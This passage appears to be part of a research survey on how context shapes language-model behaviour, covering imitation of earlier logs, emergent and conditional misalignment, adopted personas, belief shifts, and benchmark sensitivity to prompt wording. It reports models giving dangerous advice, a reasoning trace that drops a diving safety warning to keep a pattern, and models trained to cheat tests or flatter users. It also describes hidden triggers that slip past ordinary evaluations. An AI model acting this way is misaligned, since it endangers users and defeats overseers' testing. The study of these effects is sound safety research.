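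When told to choose each letter half the time, five of the six models came close to an even split. But they switched letters between consecutive choices 80% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for independent coin flips. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which would happen in about 12 of 48 sequences of fair flips. An opponent who knew of this tendency to switch could usually guess the next move, although Foster didn't show models their past choices in the game itself.

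The models seem to have treated the probabilities as quotas. They weren't simply imitating their past choices, because then they would have repeated them. When one letter was supposed to have a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Giving the models a random number generator, without the history, reduced the average error in their choice frequencies from 16–19 percentage points to 1–3.

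### Imitation and its rivals

The clearest evidence that models imitate a record comes from agents that continue another model's work. In Choi, Hwang and colleagues' *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), one model began a series of linked tasks, such as buying products that had to work together, and another model continued from the first one's log. The second model tended to take on the first one's habits. Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but when it continued from the smaller model's log, it did these things barely more often than the smaller model did. The smaller model picked up both habits when it continued from the larger model's log.

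Weaker models also generally performed better, and stronger ones worse. This held when Choi and colleagues compared only runs in which the inherited log and the model's own log had the same successes and failures, so past mistakes alone can't explain it. A stronger model's log might still contain more useful information, so the change in habits is better evidence of imitation than the change in scores. Summarizing the log reduced the imitation, which helped when a stronger model took over from a weaker one but hurt when a weaker model took over from a stronger one, whose habits were worth copying.

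Context length alone can't explain these results. A longer log wouldn't make a model check its work more in one case and less in another, and Sinha and colleagues changed the share of errors without changing the length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested length directly in conversations where users revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it answer the last message again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.069. When they repeated the word to match each original reply's word count, the score still rose by 0.068, so the benefit didn't depend on having fewer words.

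The earlier replies sometimes helped, though. In a larger set of 2,973 conversations, replacing them raised the score for calling software functions by 0.22 but lowered the score for writing code by 0.13, perhaps because later code often builds on an earlier draft.

Distraction is harder to rule out. Serval's irrelevant text disrupted the count even though it contained no mistakes to imitate, and *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra context makes models reason more briefly and check their work less. Distraction could therefore explain much of the loss when a conversation switches between tasks. It explains self-conditioning less well, because wrong totals take up as much space as correct ones and are no less relevant. But a history that contradicts the word list might be confusing in itself.

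Finally, the model may be reasonably inferring what the user wants. Someone who shows a model a failed program and asks for a repair may well want a small change, and someone who shows it a list of past choices may want the totals to balance. This explanation fits the biochemical search less well, because models wrote that they intended to explore, and telling them to explore changed nothing. It also doesn't easily fit the coding agents, because each request named the task's files.

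Şenol's other experiment provides more direct evidence against it. The models received a mathematics problem in pieces, with or without their own earlier replies in the context. Keeping the replies lowered the success rate from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information after the last piece had arrived, as it had correctly done in earlier turns. The user's messages were identical in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference. However, the contexts differed in length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

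The question remains open for self-conditioning. A user who keeps sending new words without objecting to wrong totals might seem to accept them, and Sinha and colleagues didn't test whether an objection would make the model more accurate.

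## Can examples of one task change a model's values and character on others?

Earlier text in a conversation can make a model less accurate or give it another model's habits. It can also change the model's advice and stated opinions, even on subjects the text never mentioned. Researchers first saw harmful behaviour spread to unrelated subjects after fine-tuning, and later found that a prompt can have a similar effect.

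### How one bad habit spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers intended.

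Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the model open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer normally counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

Insecure code alone didn't cause the spread. A model passed the same tests when the users in its training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that these answers, unlike the original ones, could be explained without assuming a malicious assistant.

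Some findings about emergent misalignment depend on minor details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models at first seemed to recover after seeing only a few good examples, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

### Examples in the prompt are enough

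Betley and colleagues put up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt and found no emergent misalignment. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, tried other kinds of example on 11 models from the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen families. Each prompt contained questions with bad answers on one subject (medicine, personal finance or extreme sports), followed by an ordinary question on a different subject.

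With 16 examples, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were misaligned. The rate was 10% to 13% for the other three Gemini models, 6.4% for both Grok models and less than 2% for the two Kimi models and Qwen3 Max. Two smaller Qwen models gave no misaligned answers. Without examples, the judge flagged only one answer across all the models, which was unfriendly but legal advice about a neighbour. Insecure code again had no effect on the four models Afonin and colleagues tested with it, even with 64 examples.

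Common misconceptions and superstitions also produced misaligned answers in eight of nine models, although the researchers had removed any that could directly hurt someone. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro was 24.2%. Two examples were enough to have some effect on that model, and the rate rose as the researchers added more, up to 32 examples.

Neither size nor extended reasoning protected the models. In nine comparisons between models of the same family, the larger model had a clearly higher rate in five and a clearly lower one in one. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was 12.8% with reasoning off and 15.9% with it on, a difference small enough to be chance.

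The written reasoning suggests that the models often had the information they needed to answer safely. In a sample of 264 reasoning texts, 67% contained a word such as "harm", "dangerous" or "reckless". In one case, an untrained diver asked what could go wrong on a first dive alone. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning described a conflict between giving safe advice and completing the pattern of wrong answers, and concluded that a warning would break the pattern. The model then answered that nothing bad would happen. In another run, the reasoning mentioned the pattern but gave priority to safety, and the answer listed the dangers.

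Afonin and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to a conflict between safety training and the tendency to follow the context. They tested this by adding a short instruction to prompts with the misconceptions, telling the model which of the two to prioritize.

| Model | Misaligned answers, no instruction | Told to prioritize safety | Told to prioritize the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
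| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

Three of the four models changed as predicted in both directions. The models could still give safe advice with the same examples in the prompt.

### Behaviour to continue or evidence to consult

Afonin and colleagues' prompts listed bad answers and then left a space for the next one, so the model was both exposed to harmful text and cued to write more of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the exposure from the cue in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They presented sets of eight harmful answers about finance or sports either as the assistant's replies to earlier questions or as extracts from documents to consult, keeping the wording and order the same.

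Gemini 3.1 Pro gave far more misaligned answers after the demonstrations than after the documents. The gap was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports, and the rate after documents was below 1%. Some of the test questions touched on money or physical risk, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 35 questions that didn't. On those questions, the rate for finance was 28.6% after the demonstrations and 1.1% after the documents, and the rate for sports was 31.4% and 1.4%, respectively.

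The gap came from whether the prompt presented the harmful text as something to continue, not from the question-and-answer layout. The same layout had no effect when a label described the answers as bad examples or as other people's cases. But when the researchers told the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same kind of instruction produced no misaligned answers with documents of similar length that contained safe advice, so the text also had to be harmful.

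Liu and colleagues accept that instruction-following could explain the results of the experiments in which the model was explicitly told to copy a reckless style. But the original comparison had no such instruction, and the model still continued a pattern that the layout only implied.

Models also differ in how much the source of the harmful answers affects them. Liu and colleagues placed these answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns or in a software tool's results, and asked the model to continue in the same way. Gemini's rate of misaligned answers rose by about 45 percentage points in both cases. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after finance replies attributed to it, but less than 2% of the time after the tool results.

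GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between demonstrations and documents, so this is a weakness of some models rather than a general result of reading harmful text. Even in Gemini, harmful documents retrieved by a search had little effect on answers to unrelated questions. When Gemini was told to continue the documents' style, the rate on the full set of questions was 4.5%, which wasn't reliably different from zero.

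### A character inferred from harmless facts

Examples can also imply a person without containing anything false or harmful. In early 2026, researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about everyday details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music, without mentioning his name. Given enough of these facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler. The share of such replies followed the S-curve described earlier for other personas, rising most steeply at about six facts. The model's answers to unrelated questions also became less aligned. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment scores fell much less than Llama's, which suggests that a model can adopt a character's name without adopting all of the character's views.

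The method failed with three other sets of facts, about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds. Even 90 examples barely changed the model's character, although fine-tuning on old-fashioned bird names had led a model to answer like someone living in the 1800s. The researchers suggest that facts in a prompt work only if they point to a coherent character that was well represented in the training text.

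A later test on more people supports this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and some invented types such as a Renaissance adviser. After 32 facts, Llama 3.3 70B gave the expected identity in 50.4% of replies on average. The figure was 80% to 100% for famous people and zero for some obscure ones.

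These facts resemble the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, but the task they imply is to be a particular person. Models sometimes openly treated this as a puzzle. Some of Llama's replies said the questions seemed to build a profile of someone, then guessed what that person would think. The researchers who ran the Hitler experiments describe the effect in prompts as largely role-play.

### Opinions that change after discussion or reading

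A context can change a model's opinions without implying a character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position, gave them something to do, and then asked again. They also tested actions by giving a model a task in which each available tool implied a position. For example, a model that supports veganism might choose a vegan restaurant.

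In the discussions, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In the other activities, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure, or researched that person online, and then answered questions about issues such as gun control. The table shows how often a model's position changed. The persuasion results are for arguments based on facts.

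| Activity | GPT-5, stated position | GPT-5, action | Claude Sonnet 4, stated position | Claude Sonnet 4, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Grok 4 changed most after reading, with shifts in 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its actions. Stated positions usually changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A model's stated positions were therefore an imperfect predictor of its actions. After a debate, Claude's actions changed more often than its stated positions, while GPT-5's actions changed less often than its stated positions.

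These figures don't separate the effect of the context from the changes that would occur if someone asked the same questions twice. Debate and reading also involved different questions, so the rows aren't directly comparable. But chance would not explain why reading consistently moved stated positions towards the politics of the text.

Some of the shifts may have been reasonable responses to good arguments. To test whether relevant information was responsible, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each political question. On a selection of conservative texts, 90% of Grok 4's positions shifted, both with the full text and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. This suggests that the text's general outlook mattered more than its arguments on the issue, although the method for finding relevant sentences measured only similarity of meaning and could have missed some.

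### When the internal sign of truth reverses

An assistant might state a new opinion while its internal state still marks the old one as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such a mark in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its internal state as it processed the answer. They then fitted a weighted sum of the numbers in these states that was high for true answers and low for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of internal states.

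A direction like this could track which answer the model is expected to give, and not which one is true. When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything wrongly, their first version of the direction reversed. They therefore fitted a new one that had to work on general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, and measured how well it separated the answers:

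> margin = sum over questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

A positive margin means that true answers generally score higher, and a negative one means that the order has reversed.

The researchers then placed each of two existing conversations in the context as though Gemma had taken part in it. In one, the assistant came to say it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both cases, the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed positive for general facts. The model's answers changed in a similar way.

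| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the direction switched back and forth with the speaker. The margin changed much less when the context contained a science-fiction story that the assistant had written at a user's request, even if the story was about a language model becoming conscious.

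This contrast resembles the one between demonstrations and documents. In both cases, text had a larger effect when it appeared to be the assistant's own position than when it was material the assistant had consulted or made up. Lampinen and colleagues interpret their results as role-play, but they tested only a few conversations and didn't establish that the direction caused the answers. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

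### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Fine-tuning can leave a model with a harmful tendency that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, less than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. That rate rose to 25.0% when the same questions came with an instruction to answer in a Python template, which resembled the programming tasks. With the template, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern at higher rates.

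The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and only those for fish contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip, but none when asked about being bored on a road trip.

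Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined training on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, which had seemed safe in the original study. GPT-4.1 trained on this data still passed the ordinary tests, but when the test questions included a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. In GPT-4o, further training on 10,000 helpful conversations nearly removed the effect of ordinary insecure-code training, but the Python template still raised the rate of misaligned answers about tenfold, to 0.41%.

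The harmful tendency can vary in strength from prompt to prompt. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on hundreds of prompts. They used the model's internal state before fine-tuning to measure how similar each prompt was to the training data. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average.

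The context used in training affects how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models on four habits, such as mentioning goblins, agreeing with users' wrong answers and cheating on programming tests. Each model learned its habit under one of 15 system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. The researchers measured how narrowly the habit spread:

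> narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Habits spread more widely when they were learned under a prompt close to the model's usual assistant character, with closeness again judged by internal states before training. The correlation between the prompt's distance from that character and the habit's narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

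Zhao and colleagues then tested whether this closeness was a cause. They first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt. When they later taught it to cheat on programming tests under the playful prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero, meaning the cheating was about equally common under other prompts. They conclude that all of a model's characters share a default character, and that training that changes the default affects the others.

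### Did the values change, or did the model take up a role?

These results have two possible interpretations, which lead to different expectations. The examples may change the model's values, so that it gives harmful advice because it has become more inclined to cause harm. Or the model may be playing the role that the context seems to assign it.

| Test | If the values changed | If the model took up a role |
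|---|---|---|
| Present the same harmful text as evidence | Harmful answers continue | Harmful answers mostly stop |
| Change the assigned role | The new attitude remains | The attitude changes with the role |
| Challenge a false claim | The model defends it | The model may withdraw it |
| Ask in an unrelated setting | The behaviour spreads widely | The behaviour depends on cues for the role |

When a prompt produces the effect, most of the evidence suggests that the model is playing a role, not that its values have changed. Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the harmful answers by presenting the text as documents, and the internal direction in Gemma followed whichever side of the argument the model was playing. In Afonin and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning often explained a harmful answer as following the pattern. Reasoning that mentions the harm is weaker evidence of a role, since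 someone with bad intentions would also know that the advice was harmful. Harmful advice is no safer for the person who receives it if the model is only playing a role.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared the two readings more directly. They measured whether the model's internal representations of false statements moved towards those of true ones, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. In a challenge test, they started the model off with a false claim, asked whether it was sure, and recorded how often it stood by the claim. They also checked whether it used the claim in later reasoning. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of fine-tuning.

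| Fine-tuning | Movement towards "true" | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in a historical character's voice | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More intensive training in the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad advice that causes emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model trained to speak in Darwin's voice would often withdraw one of his mistaken beliefs while still speaking as him. Prompts that named a character or listed facts about one also had little effect on the internal measure. Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning had a deeper effect, and the misaligned model defended harmful falsehoods more often (56%) than ordinary truths (35%).

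However, the false statements weren't the same in each row. The first two rows used beliefs from the character's time, while bad-advice training moved the measure most on claims such as denials of historical atrocities. The internal measure may also depend on how plausible a statement sounds. Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation alone could reverse a similar measure, so a large movement isn't proof of changed values. The two studies used different models and very different contexts, which may explain why one found little change from a prompt and the other found a complete reversal.

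Other evidence from fine-tuning is also mixed. Li and colleagues found that misalignment depended on how similar a prompt was to the training data, but that telling a model to be evil produced no such pattern. They argue that emergent misalignment is therefore not a switch to an evil character. Their result rules out a single character that appears equally everywhere, but there could still be characters tied to particular cues, which is how Dubiński and colleagues interpret conditional misalignment. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned models rated themselves as much more harmful than the original models rated themselves, but a model playing a villain might rate itself as harmful too.

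For fine-tuned models, the two readings can both be true, because a lasting change in the weights can also be conditional. Training may teach a model both a harmful way of behaving and when to use it. For prompted models, Sturgeon and colleagues tested harmless biographical facts but not the bad advice that Afonin and colleagues used. Repeating the Sturgeon challenge test after prompting with bad advice would show whether the model withdraws its harmful answers as easily as it does Darwin's mistakes.

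## What does a score on one type of task tell us?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. If a model has several strategies for the questions, its score depends both on its skill and on how often the prompt brings out each strategy. A new prompt can therefore raise or lower the score, which people usually read as a measure of skill, while every underlying skill stays the same.

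### A score as a mixture of strategies

If each answer comes from exactly one strategy, the score is a weighted sum:

> score = sum over all strategies of (how often the prompt brings out the strategy) × (the strategy's accuracy on the test items)

A hypothetical model has two strategies for solving puzzles. Recalling the answer to a similar puzzle works on 95% of familiar puzzles but only 50% of altered ones. Working out the answer from a rule works on 85% of both. The model uses recall 80% of the time with one prompt and 20% of the time with another.

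| Prompt | Score on familiar puzzles | Score on altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 80% of the time | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93% | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 85% = 57% |
| Recall 20% of the time | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 85% = 87% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 85% = 78% |

A developer who compared the two prompts only on familiar puzzles would choose the one that does 21 points worse on altered ones. Each extra 10% of recall raises the score on familiar puzzles by one point but lowers the score on altered ones by 3.5, so a large change in strategy can look like a small improvement. The riddle study described earlier is a real example of how much the choice of items matters, since the models did much better than people on genuine riddles and much worse on altered ones.

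A single score is not enough to identify the mixture of strategies that produced it. This model could score 90% on familiar puzzles by using each strategy half the time, in which case it would score 67.5% on altered puzzles. A model with only one strategy, which solves 90% of familiar puzzles, would get the same score, but its score on altered puzzles could not be predicted from it.

The accuracy in the formula has to be the strategy's accuracy on the items where the model uses it, because a model may choose its strategy item by item. If the invented model recalled an answer only when its memory was correct, and used the rule on the remaining 5% of familiar puzzles, it would score about 99% on familiar puzzles, which is higher than it would score with either strategy alone.

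### A measured case

Researchers can count how often a model writes out its reasoning, although they can rarely get such a count for each strategy it uses. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) used counts of written reasoning to study chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers. Studies usually measure the benefit of this prompting against a prompt that asks for the answer alone. But many models write out their reasoning anyway, so that baseline already includes some of the benefit.

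Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open models in three conditions. They asked for reasoning, asked for only the final answer, or forced a direct answer by writing its opening themselves and stopping the model after at most 16 more tokens. They counted a requested answer as long if it ran past 16 tokens. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the mixture formula becomes:

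> requested accuracy = (share of long answers) × (chain-of-thought accuracy) + (share of short answers) × (forced accuracy)

The benefit of chain-of-thought over requested answers then equals its benefit over forced answers multiplied by the share of short answers. The commercial model Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of competition mathematics questions even with its reasoning mode off, so 21% of its answers were short. Chain-of-thought improved its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers, so the predicted gain over requested answers is 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points.

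Rewording one sentence in the prompt changed how often models gave long answers. The researchers wrote four versions of the request for a final answer and examined the models whose share of long answers varied by at least 20 percentage points between versions. In all of these models, 13 on school mathematics and 15 on competition mathematics, accuracy rose with the share of long answers. When the models were forced to answer directly, their accuracy was nearly the same across versions, so their skill at answering directly hadn't changed.

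On school mathematics, showing the models five example questions with answers but no reasoning lowered their average accuracy by 5.67 points when they could answer freely, but raised it by 2.87 points when the researchers forced a direct answer. The demonstrations apparently made direct answers slightly more accurate but almost stopped the models from reasoning, since the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

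The formula doesn't fit exactly. On competition mathematics, long answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought on the same questions, and about a third of the long answers contained no reasoning step. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions. The formula didn't help on a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where chain-of-thought added little and a long answer was often just a long name.

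### How far wording moves scores

Formatting alone can change some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues cited in Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The ICL Consistency Test, which Weber, Bruni and Hupkes released in 2023, measured whether models' answers agreed rather than whether they were right. Eight models answered the same questions about logical inference in 96 setups, and none was consistent across them.

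Those results came from early models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models still have the problem by altering the questions in widely used benchmarks without changing the correct answers. In human and automated checks, 99.8% of the altered questions sampled kept all the necessary information. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

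| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst results in each group, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. Unlike a new layout, typos also make a question harder to read. Reasoning step by step gave little protection against changes to words, reducing Claude's average loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

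A fall in the average can hide how many individual answers changed. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in a model's results into two parts:

> total variance = variance between questions + average variance between versions of the same question

Two hypothetical models could both score 75% on a test that asks each question in several wordings. The first answers three quarters of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest wrongly in every wording, so all the variance in its results is between questions. The second answers every question correctly in three quarters of its wordings, so all the variance is between wordings of the same question. A correct answer from the second model therefore doesn't show that it would answer the same question correctly if it were reworded.

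Differences between versions accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they accounted for more than half. Romanou and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits because they ran each version only once, so any random variation in a model's answers counted as an effect of the prompt.

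Messing found a much smaller effect on the same benchmark, MMLU. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the prompt, and prompt effects made up 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. The two results are compatible because Messing's wordings were milder, and an average barely changes if a new wording corrects some answers and makes about as many others wrong.

*CombEval* (2026) gives an example of such cancellation. It tested models on 300 counting problems and on rewritten versions with the same logical structure. Models had similar average accuracy on both sets, but the weaker ones got both versions of a problem right less often than they got either one right. The newest models were more consistent.

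### When the scoring rule is at fault

*Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025) measured how much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring rule. The study gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt on six benchmarks and compared two ways of scoring the results. Conventional scoring, on multiple-choice questions, picks the option the model gives the highest probability. The alternative used a language model to judge whether the written answer was correct.

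On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, conventional scoring gave Gemma-2 accuracies from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 28 percentage points with conventional scoring and half a point with the language-model judge. The judge also made the ranking of the models more stable across prompts. The table shows the average rank correlation between prompts for the four open models, where 1 means that two prompts put the models in the same order.

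| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The improvement is large, but the ranking of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was still far from stable. The study reports a correlation of 0.90 on this benchmark, but that figure includes three commercial models. Adding models that are clearly stronger than the rest raises the correlation but doesn't make comparisons between similarly scoring models more reliable.

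People who checked a sample of answers agreed well with the judge. For 73% of the questions, the answers were right under all 12 prompts or wrong under all 12. That share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. So better scoring removes most of the variation in average scores, but the wording of the prompt still changed whether the answer was right on about a quarter of the questions.

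One badly designed prompt can dominate an analysis. Messing also wrote a fifth MMLU prompt, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran out of space before reaching an answer. Messing excluded this prompt. Including it and counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the uncertainty from 2.7% to 70%.

A scoring program can also fail to find an answer in a model's output. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (Manik and Wang, 2026) reports that Phi-4-Reasoning gave no final answer that could be extracted for 96% to 98% of school mathematics problems. Its near-zero accuracy is therefore poor evidence of its mathematical ability, though it matters to anyone who needs answers that software can read.

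The opposite mistake is to reward a useless strategy. Manik and Wang found that the correct option was in position A for all 500 questions in their copy of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model that always chose A would have scored 100%, but 23.8% after they shuffled the options.

Better scoring doesn't explain everything Romanou and colleagues found. Their benchmarks asked for an answer letter, so some of the losses may come from replies in the wrong format. But the two studies mostly changed different things. *Flaw or Artifact?* reworded instructions and changed how the prompt asked for an answer, while the largest losses in *Brittlebench* usually came from typos and added characters. Where both used paraphrases, the results largely agree, since paraphrasing lowered scores by less than 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5.

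### Facts, opinions and the setting

Sensitivity also depends on the kind of question. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three surveys of opinions and values. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models at temperature 0 and measured how often each model gave its most common answer to a question across different versions of the prompt.

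| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Labels of the options | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The figures for option order may be unreliable. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched substitute labels to the original letters, but not how they matched reordered opinion options to their content. If they compared letters alone, a model that kept the same opinion would have looked inconsistent. Without the option-order row, the averages are about 0.91 and 0.86, so opinions were still less stable, but by a smaller margin.

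A likely reason is that an opinion question has no correct answer to keep the model's replies consistent, so a slight preference for an option's label or place in the list can outweigh a slight preference for its content. Kamal and colleagues conclude that one answer to a political question is not evidence of a stable belief.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy on two short-text classification tasks for each of five models. The loss reached 47 points on AG News, where the task is to identify the topic of a news item. The same change had no effect on reasoning benchmarks, so testing a prompt format on one type of task can't establish that it won't lower accuracy on another.

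A model's deployment context can affect its answers more than the exact wording of the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries on various traits. Rewording the prompt significantly changed 8.9% of the results, while changing the deployment context changed 35.6%. Almost all the effects of wording involved subjective traits. A tester who tries many paraphrases in a single deployment context could therefore miss most of the variation that users will encounter.

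### Do rankings survive a change of prompt?

A buyer may not care about the exact score if the best model stays the best. Some evidence on this is reassuring. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models by how often they gave harmful answers, using 12 different prompts for the model that judged them. The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau:

> tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

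Six models form 15 pairs, so the average tau of 0.89 means that two judge prompts disagreed, on average, about the order of slightly less than one pair. Most of the disagreement was about two models with similar levels of safety, whose order depended on the judge's prompt in 84% of resampled tests, compared with at most 1% for any other pair. The study varied only the judge's instructions, so it doesn't show how the six models would respond if their own prompts were reworded.

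Model rankings can also stay broadly stable when the prompt changes. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three kinds of prompt. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Some models moved up or down by as many as seven places, but only in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close. The strongest and weakest groups stayed separate.

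Other rankings were much less stable. Among the six open models in *Brittlebench*, a single change to the questions altered the order in 63% of cases. That figure includes any swap, even between models with nearly equal scores. Without demonstrations, the average rank correlation with the original order ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, depending on the change.

The instructions given to a judge can also change how models rank. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average tau of only 0.18 when judges assessed whether answers about a passage were correct, but no reversals when they assessed open-ended dialogue. So although Kamal and colleagues found factual answers more stable, rankings based on factual questions aren't always more stable.

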